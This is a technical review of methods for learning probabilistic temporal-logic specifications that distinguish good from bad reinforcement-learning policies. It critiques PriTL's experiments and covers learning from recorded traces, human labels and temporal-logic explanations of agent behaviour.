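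In that comparison, P>x[F a] ∧ P>y[G ¬h] would also separate the examples for suitable thresholds, and it is closer to the task. PriTL selects ¬h U a because that formula has size 3 instead of 5. However, ¬h U a allows an agent to fall into a hole after reaching the camp, which the good policies hardly ever do.

The threshold in P>0.49[F G a] is roughly halfway between the good policies, which settle at the camp on more than 99% of their runs, and the bad ones, which settle there on less than 1%. The formula does not describe an agent that settles there about half of the time, as a reader might assume. The exact midpoint must be above 0.495, so the published thresholds are accurate only to about 0.01. The gap is just as wide for P>0.5[G F ¬a], but there it follows from how Roy and colleagues selected the policies. They kept only bad policies that satisfied F G a, the negation of G F ¬a, with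 probability above 0.99.

The two thresholds in P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] are harder to explain, since the two camps play the same part in the task. They come from the set-cover step, which doesn't use the midpoint rule. If 0.99 is a midpoint anyway, some policy trained only to reach a also reached b on about 98% of its runs. The combination would then depend on a difference of about 0.02, which the tolerance would have ruled out for a single formula. Alternatively, PriTL may have picked a value near the top of a wide range of equally good thresholds, in which case the 0.99 has no particular meaning. Publishing the probabilities behind the formula would show which explanation is correct.

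### Well-trained against half-trained policies

In the second experiment, the optimal and suboptimal policies had the same task but succeeded at different rates. Roy and colleagues took policies from the middle of training and called a policy optimal if it satisfied the task with probability at least 0.95, and suboptimal if the probability was between 0.5 and 0.9. They collected at least 30 of each for four tasks and ran PriTL on samples of 10 to 60 chains, half from optimal policies and half from suboptimal ones.

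| Task | Chains in the sample | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| ¬h U a | 10 to 60 | P>0.9[G ¬h] |
| G F a ∨ G F b | 10 to 60 | P>0.93[G F a ∨ G F b] |
| F(a ∧ F b) | 10 | P>0.97[F b] |
| F(a ∧ F b) | more than 10 | P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b] |
| G F a ∧ F b | up to 40 | P>0.92[F b] |
| G F a ∧ F b | 50 and 60 | P>0.92[G F a] ∧ P>0.95[F b] |

PriTL was almost certain to find a formula, because the labels guarantee that the task itself separates the examples. Its values are at least 0.95 on one side and less than 0.9 on the other, so the gap exceeds the tolerance of 0.05. All four tasks are also within the limits on size and depth. The experiment therefore tests whether a formula no larger than the task describes it well.

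The task F(a ∧ F b) is to visit a and then b, but the learned formula, P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b], does not require that order. An agent that always visits b first, then goes to a and stays there, satisfies the formula but never completes the task. The examples did not rule this formula out, presumably because the bad policies attempted the right order and often failed, and none reliably visited a and b in the wrong order.

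F(a ∧ F b) has size 5, the same as the combination, so simplicity doesn't explain the loss. According to the published pseudocode, PriTL never measured the ordered formula, because finding the combination had already lowered the size bound to 4. A user who suspects that order matters can use PRISM to evaluate F(a ∧ F b) directly on the example chains.

The formula learned for ¬h U a, P>0.9[G ¬h], is also weaker than the task, because an agent that avoids the holes but never goes near the camp satisfies it. Roy and colleagues still count all of these as "expected" formulas, which is generous. For G F a ∧ F b, the formula from the larger samples covers both parts of the task, though it bounds their probabilities separately. The formula for G F a ∨ G F b repeats its task exactly.

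That formula has size 7 as printed, but it is equivalent to G F(a ∨ b), which has size 5 and the same depth. The theorem guarantees an answer no larger than the smallest single formula that fits, so PriTL should have returned the shorter version or something smaller. Perhaps Roy and colleagues rewrote the answer to resemble the task.

Small samples produced less complete formulas. The threshold in P>0.97[F b] shows how little evidence supported it. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, a midpoint of about 0.97 allows a gap of at most 0.07 between the good and bad policies, so the best bad policy must have reached b on at least 93% of its runs. The tolerance requires a gap of more than 0.05, so the formula barely passed the test, and a larger sample overturned it.

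For G F a ∧ F b, the learned formula did not include camp a until the sample had more than 40 chains. The largest sample had 60 chains, and there is no evidence that the formulas had stopped changing by then. A reviewer with five good and five bad policies, a more likely number in practice, should expect the formula to change when more policies are added.

Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of chains for the two tasks whose formula stayed the same. For the other two, it jumped when the short formula stopped working and PriTL had to search further.

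### Two versions of a contract-signing protocol

The last experiment doesn't involve reinforcement learning, but it is the easiest to check by hand. It uses EGL, a protocol designed by Even, Goldreich and Lempel that lets two parties who don't trust each other sign a contract over a network. Each party has N pairs of secrets and is bound by the contract once the other party knows both secrets in any one of those pairs.

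The protocol has two phases. Each party first receives one secret from each of the other's pairs, chosen at random, without the sender learning which one. The parties then send each other all their secrets bit by bit, with A going first. The two versions differ only in the order of this second phase:

- In EGL1, A sends one bit of every secret, and then B does the same.
- In EGL2, A sends one bit of the first secret in every pair, and B does the same. They then repeat this for the second secrets.

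For each N from 1 to 7, Roy and colleagues gave PriTL the EGL1 chain as the only positive example and the EGL2 chain as the only negative one. The proposition kA is true when A knows a full pair of B's secrets, and kB is true when B knows a full pair of A's. With formulas limited to size 6, PriTL learned P>p[¬kA U kB], which means that B is likely to complete a pair before A does. The threshold p rose with N, and PriTL found no formula for N above 5.

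EGL1 is the less fair version, so "positive" is only a label here. Norman and Shmatikov (2006), in *Analysis of Probabilistic Contract Signing*, had already shown that B completes a pair first with probability 1 under EGL1. In the final round A sends the last bit of every secret before B sends the last bit of any, so B can stop with A's commitment in hand while A has none from B.

Under EGL2, the probability follows from the order of the final round:

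1. A sends the last bits of its first secrets. This completes a pair for B unless B already had the first secret of every pair, which has probability 2⁻ᴺ.
2. In that case B sends the last bits of its own first secrets. This completes a pair for A unless A also had the first secret of every pair, again with probability 2⁻ᴺ.
3. If that fails too, A sends its second secrets and B completes a pair first after all.

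B therefore comes first with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ + 4⁻ᴺ. This approaches 1 as N grows, in line with Norman and Shmatikov's analysis. The gap between the two versions is 2⁻ᴺ − 4⁻ᴺ, and PriTL's results can be compared with it directly:

| Pairs N | EGL1 | EGL2 | Gap | Midpoint | Published threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.88 | 0.37 s |
| 2 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.188 | 0.906 | 0.90 | 0.38 s |
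| 3 | 1 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.945 | 0.94 | 0.68 s |
| 4 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.971 | 0.97 | 1.31 s |
| 5 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.985 | none listed | none listed |
| 6 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.992 | no formula | none listed |

The calculated midpoints agree with the published thresholds to within 0.01. Roy and colleagues report a formula for N = 1 to 5 but list only four thresholds and four running times. At N = 5 the gap for this formula is 0.030, below the tolerance, so PriTL could not have accepted it, and the text should probably read "1 to 4".

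A shrinking gap between the protocols would thus explain the missing results for larger N. The protocols still behave differently at N = 6, but the difference is too small for the tolerance. The threshold rises because EGL2 becomes less fair as the number of pairs grows, which raises the midpoint. EGL1 is equally unfair throughout, though the rising threshold is also easy to misread as a sign that EGL1 becomes less fair.

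EGL4, another version that Norman and Shmatikov analyse, would have been a better negative example. As the number of pairs grows, B's probability of coming first in EGL4 approaches 1/2, and the gap between EGL4 and EGL1 widens from 0.25 for one pair towards 0.5.

The protocol also gives some idea of how PriTL performs on larger chains. According to PRISM's *Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol (Even, Goldreich & Lempel)*, the EGL1 chain has 28,830 states for five pairs with two-bit secrets, about 180 times as many as an average chain in the largest frozen-lake sample. For ten pairs it has 55.6 million. But Roy and colleagues give no running times for the searches that found nothing, which take the longest. With two propositions there are about 36,000 LTL formulas up to size 6, before the depth limit and pruning, and a search that never succeeds has to go through all that remain. Some of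 that time may be avoidable, because Roy and colleagues kept PRISM's default computation engine, while PRISM's tutorial on the protocol recommends switching to another one for this model.

### Weaknesses of the design

The samples contain less evidence than their size suggests. In the first experiment, Roy and colleagues checked every ten episodes and saved the first ten policies to exceed a probability of 0.99. If the probability stayed above that level, all ten came from about 100 of the run's 5,000 episodes and may be nearly the same policy. The second experiment checked after every episode, so its policies could be even more alike. Ten policies from ten separate training runs would have been a much better sample of what training on a task produces.

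Roy and colleagues also never tested a learned formula on policies outside the sample given to PriTL. They chose the midpoint threshold to reduce overfitting, and they could test whether it does by training more policies on the same tasks and counting how many fall on the correct side of the threshold. Without this test, the experiments show that the formulas fit the examples, which the algorithm already guarantees. The changes between small and large samples are the only evidence about overfitting, and they are not encouraging.

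The frozen-lake tasks also favoured PriTL because every policy had learned an LTL task over the same three propositions that PriTL used, so the propositions were sure to be relevant. Most agents learn from numerical rewards, and the difference between a good agent and a bad one may depend on something that no defined proposition describes. All the policies were also tables for a single 64-cell grid.

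Roy and colleagues do not compare PriTL with another method. They explain that no existing tool learns arbitrary temporal specifications from Markov chains, which is a fair reason for not including a direct rival. They could still have used as a baseline a simple program that measures a dozen standard patterns, such as G ¬h, F b and G F a, and reports the one with the widest gap. Several of PriTL's answers are patterns of this kind, so it is unclear how much the full search adds. They also did not vary the tolerance, the depth limit or L to see how much the answers depend on them.

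They describe the formulas as concise and descriptive, but did not test them on readers. It is unclear whether a person who sees P>0.49[F G a] would understand the policy correctly, and the 0.49 threshold gives some reason for doubt.

The description of the second experiment is also inconsistent. The main text names KC as the training algorithm and gives its slow convergence as the reason. The appendix names CF, gives its lower stability as the reason, and then refers to KC in the next sentence. This probably has little effect on the results, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which algorithm was used or check the code.

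Finally, PriTL requires all the transition probabilities to build its chains, whereas the agents learned by trial and error, using Shao and Kwiatkowska's algorithm, without being told them. These probabilities are readily available for a grid with known slip probabilities. For a robot or a piece of software in ordinary use, they may be unknown, and recorded runs may be the only data available.

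## Learning from recorded traces and human labels

PriTL works from complete Markov chains, including every transition probability. Someone who has tested a delivery robot for a month usually has only recordings of its runs, and perhaps colleagues who can judge whether the robot behaved acceptably in each run. From the recordings, the tester can still estimate the probability that a policy satisfies a formula, either by counting the traces that satisfy it or by first fitting a model to the traces. Human judgements are about single runs, so learning from them produces a formula without a probability. A reviewer can then measure the probability that each policy satisfies that formula.

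### Counting traces

Suppose a reviewer records C runs of a policy, and a fraction q of them satisfy an LTL formula. This fraction is an estimate of the satisfaction probability p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε, whatever the value of p:

Pr(|q − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²C).

If α is the largest acceptable chance of such an error, it is enough to record

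C = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

runs. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) applies the same formula to trajectories of Markov chains.

PriTL's tolerance of 0.05 suggests ε = 0.025. If the estimated gap exceeds 0.05, every positive policy's estimate is more than 0.025 above the midpoint threshold and every negative policy's is more than 0.025 below it, so the true probabilities fall on the same sides as long as each estimate is within ε of its true value. With α = 0.05, this requires ln 40 / 0.00125, or about 2,950 traces.

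That number covers one formula and one policy. PriTL compares many formulas on many policies, and one bad estimate could produce a false formula. The chance of at least one bad estimate is at most the sum of the individual chances, so dividing α by the number of estimates keeps that chance at or below 5%. Ten good policies, ten bad ones and the 186 frozen-lake formulas up to size 3 require 3,720 estimates. Each policy then needs ln(2 × 3,720 / 0.05) / 0.00125, or about 9,530 traces.

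| Formulas | Policies | Estimates | Traces per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,950 |
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 7,890 |
| 186 | 20 | 3,720 | 9,530 |
| 7,314 | 20 | 146,280 | 12,470 |

Searching more formulas requires few extra traces, because the same recordings serve for all of them and the number of traces needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates. Greater precision requires many more traces, since halving ε quadruples the number needed.

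Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, especially for probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, 119 runs without a fall are enough to show with 95% confidence that the probability of a fall is below 2.5%, because an agent that fell in at least 2.5% of runs would complete all 119 without falling with probability at most 0.975¹¹⁹, just under 0.05.

However, the result is slightly weaker than PriTL's. An estimated gap above 0.05 shows only that the true gap is above zero, and the search may miss a formula whose true gap is between 0.05 and 0.10. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, start in the same way and come from a policy that did not change during recording, so it does not apply to a log of runs that someone chose to save for a particular reason.

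Counting would also make the fast bit-row enumeration for traces available again in PriTL's search. But PriTL could no longer safely discard formulas for having probability zero or one from every state, because no number of traces can establish either probability.

### What a finite recording cannot settle

A recording ends, whereas LTL describes infinite traces. For some formulas a finite beginning is enough to decide the matter, and for others it never is:

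| Formula | Can a finite beginning prove it? | Can a finite beginning refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| F a | yes, once a is true | no |
| G ¬h | no | yes, once h is true |
| ¬h U a | yes, if a comes before any h | yes, if h comes before any a |
| G F a | no | no |
| F G a | no | no |

G F a requires the agent to keep returning to the camp forever. We can't tell from a recording whether it will, because it may stop returning or start returning regularly after the recording ends. More recordings don't help, since each also leaves the agent's later behavior unknown.

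Even for F a, the estimate depends on the length of the recordings. On the three-state lake, the cautious agent has a 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, chance of still being at the start after ten moves. If the reviewer stops recording then and counts these runs as failures, the expected estimate falls from 0.967 to 0.939. The risky policy's estimate hardly changes, because that agent leaves the start sooner. Short recordings therefore make slow policies look worse than they are, and here they narrow the gap between the policies from 0.167 to 0.140. The effect is negligible after 20 moves, but a reviewer can't tell that without knowing how fast the agent moves.

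*A PAC Learning Algorithm* expresses this knowledge as a number of steps T, the ε-recurrence time. If a program classifies trajectories of this length, the expected share it counts as satisfying the formula is within ε of the true probability. Sampling error adds to this difference, so keeping the total within 0.025 by allowing 0.0125 for each takes about 11,800 traces for a single formula and policy, four times as many as before.

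Some knowledge of this kind is unavoidable. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance, and 0 otherwise. An observer who has seen only tails cannot tell which case holds after any finite number of tosses.

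The alternative is linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them only up to the last position of the recording. F a means that a is true at some position in the trace, and G a means that a is true at every position. X φ is false at the last position because there is no next one. Every LTLf formula is either true or false on each recording, so the recordings that satisfy it can always be counted.

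But some formulas lose their usual meaning. On a non-empty finite trace, G F a and F G a both hold exactly when a is true at the last position, so they no longer distinguish returning to the camp repeatedly from staying there. One of the frozen-lake tasks, G F a ∧ G F ¬a ∧ G ¬h, required the agent to keep leaving the camp and returning. As an LTLf formula, it requires a to be both true and false at the last position, so no non-empty recording satisfies it. The reviewer would have to replace it with a property that a finite recording can satisfy, such as several visits to the camp separated by absences.

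Safety formulas become weaker in a less obvious way. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of falling into a hole on every move, it gets through 50 moves safely with probability 0.95 but is certain to fall in eventually. The formula P>0.9[G ¬h] is therefore true of its 50-move recordings but false of its infinite runs, so a formula learned from recordings should be reported with their length.

### When to stop recording

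The trace counts in the first table assume that the reviewer fixes the number of traces in advance, but far fewer are often enough. In the experiment that produced P>0.76[G ¬h], the gap between the good and bad policies was about 0.46. Estimates accurate to within 0.115 are certain to reveal a gap that wide, and they require about 450 traces per policy instead of 9,530, even with all 3,720 estimates. The reviewer doesn't know the gap beforehand, so the natural approach is to keep recording traces until the estimates for the good and bad policies clearly differ.

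Doing this with ordinary confidence intervals invalidates the guarantee. A 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size chosen beforehand, and recomputing it after more traces adds another chance of error. Kueffner and colleagues prove that a standard interval recomputed after every sample, indefinitely, will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. They find this mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier methods that estimate an MDP's probabilities in repeated rounds, including the one in *A PAC Learning Algorithm*. That paper's calculation for Markov chains is unaffected because it fixes the number of traces first.

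A confidence sequence solves the problem by giving an interval for every sample size, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The simplest construction divides the remaining 5% among a planned series of checks. If the ith check receives a share of 6/(π²i²), the shares add up to one. A reviewer who checks one estimate after 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 traces gets intervals of ±0.037, ±0.030 and ±0.023. Reaching ±0.025 takes up to twice as many traces as with a single check, but the reviewer can stop at any check or continue past the third.

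More refined sequences give narrower intervals by accounting for the fact that successive estimates share most of their data. In experiments by Kueffner and colleagues, their methods needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as an earlier baseline method. Those experiments involved a harder task, finding the highest probability of reaching a goal in an MDP while choosing which actions to try, so the result does not predict the reduction in samples when counting the runs of a fixed policy.

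### Fitting a model first

The other way to use recordings is to reconstruct the Markov chain and give it to PriTL. This is simple if the recordings show the state at every step. The estimated probability of moving from state s to s′ is the share of recorded visits to s that continued to s′. PRISM can then compute the probability of any LTL formula in the fitted chain, including G F a.

Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can cause large errors in the satisfaction probability. Suppose an agent mostly stays where it is, and on each move has a probability of 0.001 of reaching the camp and 0.001 of falling into the hole. It eventually reaches the camp with probability 0.5. In 10,000 recorded moves from the start, the reviewer should expect about ten arrivals and ten falls, but seven arrivals and thirteen falls would not be unusual. A chain fitted to those counts would put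 the probability of F a at 0.35. This is off by 0.15, although the transition probabilities for the camp and the hole are each off by only 0.0003, because the 10,000 moves contain only 20 outcomes.

Transitions missing from the recordings are more dangerous. Under the cautious policy, a move from the start ends in the hole with probability 0.01, so there is a 61% chance that none of 50 recorded moves ends in a fall. If none does, the fitted chain has no route to the hole, and G ¬h gets probability 1. For formulas such as F G a, a single missing transition out of the camp can change the probability from 0 to 1. The model checker returns a definite number for G F a, but that number depends on the assumption that unseen transitions are impossible.

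A more careful method gives every transition a probability interval and computes the lowest and highest satisfaction probability that the intervals allow. Kueffner and colleagues note that no method, including this one, can give a guarantee about infinite runs without knowing which transitions are possible, or at least a lower limit on the probability of any that are. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) presents an algorithm that learns an unknown MDP while looking for a policy that satisfies a temporal logic formula. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the size of the MDP, the size of the formula's automaton and a time horizon. According to Kueffner and colleagues, however, the method depends on the MDP's mixing time, roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. The only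 general limit on that time is exponential in the size of the MDP.

For reinforcement learning, a fitted model has a clear advantage over counting because it can draw on the recordings of all 20 policies. The ice is equally slippery for every policy, so a reviewer can estimate the MDP's transitions from the combined recordings and then fix each policy in the fitted MDP. This requires recorded actions as well as states, and access to the policies. It also works only for situations that at least some of the policies reached.

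### Heart rhythms and an alga's clock

Many recordings show only the propositions, not the state. On the frozen lake, for example, every cell of empty ice produces the same empty set of propositions. A common choice for such data is a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose unobserved states produce the observed symbols with certain probabilities. A fitting program adjusts the model's probabilities to make the recorded data as likely as it can.

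Bartocci, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2014), in *Data-Driven Statistical Learning of Temporal Logic Properties*, searched for formulas in this way eleven years before PriTL. They start from two sets of signals, fit a statistical model to each, and look for a formula that is likely to hold under one model and unlikely to hold under the other. They estimate these probabilities by simulating the fitted models and counting the traces that satisfy the formula, so they can generate as many traces as they like, however few were recorded. Their formulas include time limits in seconds, which an optimisation algorithm chooses.

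They compare formulas using the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas PriTL uses the difference. A ratio captures differences between rare failure rates, such as falls on 4% of runs versus 0.1%, which PriTL misses because they are within its tolerance. But a ratio depends heavily on the smaller probability, which is harder to estimate.

Bartocci and colleagues first applied their method to the daily clock of *Ostreococcus tauri*, a single-celled alga. Three genes that suppress one another drive the clock, and light stabilises it. They wanted a formula that distinguishes algae with 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness from algae in constant light. They wrote by hand a formula requiring the oscillation at the clock's normal frequency to always stay at least as strong as a threshold θ, and learned only θ. The best value was about 0.149, which gave the formula a probability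 of 0.84 in alternating light and 0.01 in constant light. Because the formula was handwritten and the statistical model came from earlier work, this case tests only the last step of the method.

The second application tests the whole method on heart recordings in which each beat has a duration and a label, N for a normal beat and V for a premature ventricular beat. For one patient, Bartocci and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models with two to six states to each rhythm and kept the one that best balanced fit and simplicity. They then tried short patterns of beats, combined the most promising ones with "or", and optimised the time limits.

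| Abnormal rhythm | Learned pattern | Probability, abnormal | Probability, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigeminy | V and N alternate for about 3.8 s | 0.9994 | 0.016 |
| Trigeminy | V N N repeats for about 4.25 s | 0.9968 | 0.004 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | only V for about 1.25 s | 0.9998 | 0.05 |

Physicians recognise bigeminy and trigeminy by the same patterns that the search found, which is good evidence that it finds meaningful formulas. The ratio alone was not enough to select the bigeminy formula, because two simpler formulas had a better ratio. These two held in only about 80% of the abnormal signals, so Bartocci and colleagues also considered the probability that a formula holds in the abnormal rhythm.

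They then tested the formulas on actual recordings from other patients. The trigeminy formula was true of 92% of the abnormal signals but also of 29% of the normal ones, far above the 0.4% under the fitted model. Nearly all of these false alarms came from people with slow heartbeats, in whom one stray V with two N's on either side can fill 4.25 seconds. Lengthening the pattern to 7 seconds reduced the false alarms to 1.4% and still caught 91% of the abnormal signals. The abnormal model was based on three recordings from a single patient, and simulating it thousands of times could not add the variety that those recordings lacked. Testing on new examples exposed this problem, and Roy and colleagues did not do such a test.

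### Classifying single recordings

Bartocci and Bortolussi later stopped using a fitted model. In *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017), written with Nenzi and Silvetti, they explain that building a good model can be very difficult, and they learn a formula directly from trajectories labelled normal or anomalous.

Data are scarce without simulations, so the method measures the margin by which each trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. This margin is called robustness, and it is defined in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical signals. If a formula requires the speed to stay above 5 and the lowest speed in a recording is 7, the robustness is 2. A formula's score is the difference between its average robustness on the normal and on the anomalous trajectories, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. A genetic algorithm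 keeps the best formulas, swaps parts between them and makes occasional random changes, with a penalty for length.

This method made no errors in cross-validation on 2,000 synthetic ship tracks, half of them anomalous. One learned formula requires a ship to keep one coordinate above 22.46 until the other drops to 31.65 or below, within a time window. An earlier method based on decision trees misclassified about 1% of the tracks and produced a much longer formula.

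The second dataset, 288 breaths of ventilated patients, was harder. In half of the breaths, the patient had tried to breathe in but failed to trigger the ventilator. The genetic algorithm misclassified 17% and the decision trees 23%. Stretching whole breaths to equal length reduced the error to 5%, but a monitor that has to react during the breath cannot use such data. An older genetic algorithm that relied on simulations from a fitted model was wrong about half the time when Nenzi and colleagues ran it directly on either dataset. The robustness score and the other changes therefore make up for the missing model.

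In *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, Saveri and Bortolussi (2024) keep the score but replace the genetic algorithm. They represent millions of formulas as points in a space where formulas with similar robustness on the same signals are close together. An optimiser picks a promising point, then the program looks up the nearest stored formula and scores it.

Direct classification suits cases where each trajectory is either normal or anomalous, such as a ship's track or a breath, but not cases where two policies produce the same runs at different rates. No formula about single runs can tell the cautious policy from the risky one more than about 64% of the time, however the learner scores it. Comparing these policies requires probabilities, either estimated by counting runs or computed from a model.

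Recordings may also contain errors, and Fahim and colleagues try to learn LTLf formulas despite them. Their method assumes that at most k entries of a trace are incorrect, where an entry is the truth value of one proposition at one position. It replaces each trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k entries. The learned formula must fit at least one member of each group, apart from a permitted share of exceptions. The groups grow quickly with k. For a ten-step trace over three propositions, the group has 31 members when k = 1 and 466 when k = 2.

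The results are modest. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four cases, Fahim and colleagues' method learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied, which reverses the implication and omits the condition that the room is hot. In six further tests, the method usually recovered part of the intended formula, but it did not return an equivalent formula in any of the ten. It still came closer than an existing method that allows for wrong labels but not wrong entries.

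Accepting any member of a group is also lenient. If the same trace appears among both the positive and the negative examples, the learner can separate the two copies by "correcting" one of them, so it could mistake ordinary chance for a faulty sensor when the recordings come from uncertain policies.

### Labels from a person

All these methods need labels. In Learn-pCTL, an expert labels states, but people often find it easier to judge a whole run. The active learner by Roy and Huang chooses which runs people judge, so that each judgement rules out as many wrong formulas as possible. It learns LTLf formulas, which do not include probabilities.

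The program keeps a version space, the set of all formulas up to a certain size and depth that fit the labels so far, starting with the labels of ten initial traces. It takes the smallest formula as its working hypothesis and compares it with the others one at a time, asking the teacher to label a trace on which the two disagree. The program then removes every formula that the label contradicts, including one of the two it compared. If it removes the hypothesis, the other formula becomes the new hypothesis.

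To find such a trace, the program first searches a pool of short ones. If that fails, it builds a trace step by step, working out after each step what the rest of the trace would have to satisfy. For example, if the formulas are a U b and F b, a first step at which nothing is true makes a U b false, while F b still requires b. A second step with b true then gives a trace that satisfies F b and violates a U b. If the search tries every possibility and finds no difference, the formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking for a label.

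Every answer removes at least one meaning from the version space, and correct answers never remove the meaning the teacher has in mind. If the searched formulas have N different meanings, including the intended one, the program therefore finds the intended meaning after at most N − 1 questions. This bound is extremely loose. For targets of size 7, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas, but the teacher labelled only 21 traces on average, including the first ten.

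Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas with five random starting points each. For 20 of the targets, the program could query any sequence of events. The other 16 belonged to small simulated worlds, such as an office, a taxi and a room with a locked door, where it could query only possible runs. When the program compared the hypothesis with all rivals, it identified the target in all 180 runs. Beyond the initial ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 queries when it could use any sequence and 2.5 in the simulated worlds.

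A learned formula counts as "identified" in a simulated world if it agrees with the target on every trace possible there. In the taxi world, "the passenger arrives" and "the passenger gets in and later arrives" are interchangeable, because nobody can arrive without getting in. The program may return either, and it returned the target itself in only 30 of its 80 runs in these worlds. If a reviewer uses a formula that differs from the target in another environment, it may no longer mean what the teacher intended.

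Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut in which the program stops when the three highest-ranked rivals yield no further question. It saved fewer than four questions per run on average and hardly any time. Depending on the ranking, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 runs with free sequences and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds. The program can then test its final formula on fresh random traces. If the formula agrees with the teacher on P of them in a row, its error rate is at most ln(1/α)/P with confidence 1 − α. This is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Bounding the error rate at 5% with 95% confidence takes 60 traces, far fewer than the 2,950 for estimating a probability, because the test only has to rule out frequent disagreement.

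The guarantee holds only for traces like those in the test. With free sequences, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21 of them. The test runs came from an agent that chose its actions at random and rarely got far enough for the difference to matter. The undetected formulas disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of such runs. A trained agent goes to quite different places, so a test of a policy should use traces from that policy's own runs.

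The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language. The program first prompts the teacher for the kind of problem, for example that something happened that should not have, or that events came in the wrong order. It may then prompt for the requirement itself, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which it turns into a formula. Hints can change the order in which the program tries candidate formulas or restrict which ones it tries.

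When hints about the kind of problem were used to restrict the search, correct hints reduced the total number of labelled traces by 10% with free sequences and by 16% in the simulated worlds. Incorrect hints lowered the success rate to 74 of 100 runs and 43 of 80, respectively, a harm much larger than the benefit of correct hints. This happened because the program widens its search only when no formula in the restricted set fits the labels. Hints that changed only the search order saved few traces, but even wrong ones never prevented the program from identifying the formula, so they are the safer choice when the teacher is unsure.

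A program that knew the target formula gave all the labels and hints in these experiments, with no human participants. Roy and Huang did not test translating hints from ordinary language into formulas. They also set the size limit to one more than the target's size, which nobody would know in practice. Human error is probably the biggest obstacle, since a single wrong label permanently removes the intended formula from the version space. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with human users to future work.

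If the labels are reliable, the learned formula can replace the search over policies. The person's judgements determine which runs are acceptable, and the share of a policy's traces that satisfy the formula shows how often it produces such runs. Because the formula is fixed before anyone looks at the policies' recordings, 20 policies require only 20 estimates, each using about 5,350 traces for an accuracy of ±0.025. The result is a statement about how well a policy meets a requirement, such as "more than 90% of this policy's 50-step runs are acceptable", whereas a PriTL formula describes what separates one group of policies from another.

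## Other ways to explain a policy with temporal logic

A PriTL formula contrasts two groups of policies. A person may instead want to know why an agent turned left, or what one agent tends to do. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) calls explanations of single decisions local and explanations of the whole policy global. A typical local method highlights the pixels on a game screen that most affected one move. Temporal logic is better suited to global explanations, because its formulas describe behaviour over many steps.

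A description of a single policy still needs something to compare it with, since a formula that every policy satisfies is uninformative. PriTL uses bad policies for the comparison, and other methods use a random agent, newly trained policies or the user's own expectations:

| Approach | Who supplies the formula | What is compared | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriTL | The program | Good policies with bad ones | A formula with probability bounds |
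| Plan queries | The user | A desired plan with one policy's behaviour | "Yes", or reasons why the plan fails |
| Clip queries | The user, through menus | A described scene with recorded runs | Video clips |
| Strategy templates | The program | One agent's runs with a random agent's | Short formulas for each type of run |
| Search by retraining | The program | The policy's choices with those of newly trained policies | A goal and a constraint |
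| Weighted formulas | A neural network | One policy's runs with random ones | A goal and a constraint, with weights |
| Bayesian contrast | The program | Two sets of plans | Formulas ranked by probability |

### Asking whether a plan is possible

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let a user ask why a team of agents doesn't follow a different plan. In their running example, three rescue robots have to fight a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. The user lists some tasks in order and names the robots that should do each one. The program turns the list τ₁, τ₂, … into the formula

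P>0[F(τ₁ ∧ F(τ₂ ∧ …))],

which is true if the policy has any chance at all of completing the tasks in that order. Boggess and colleagues describe the language as PCTL*, a logic that contains both PCTL and PLTL, but they use only this pattern, which is already PLTL. Their longest query has eight tasks and therefore a nesting depth of 8, far beyond PriTL's limit of 2. Checking one given formula takes much less work than searching for an unknown one.

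The program checks the query on a simplified model built from sampled runs. Its states record only which agent has completed which task, so even four warehouse robots with eight tasks need just 1,089 states. If PRISM finds no path that fits the query, the program runs the policy ten more times, for up to 50 steps each, from states that already match part of the plan. If the plan still fails, the program explains the failure in three steps:

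1. It finds the first task that no path completes in the requested order.
2. It collects the states in which agents have just completed that task, and computes a shortest and/or description that distinguishes them from all other states.
3. It puts the part of the description closest to the query into words, corrects the query accordingly, and repeats until the plan works.

Suppose the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle, robot I to rescue the victim, and robots II and III to fight the fire last. The program outputs that the robots must fight the fire before they remove the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. The model contains only what this policy did, so these requirements may not be facts about the environment. The program would give the same answer if the robots fought the fire first even though the environment didn't require it.

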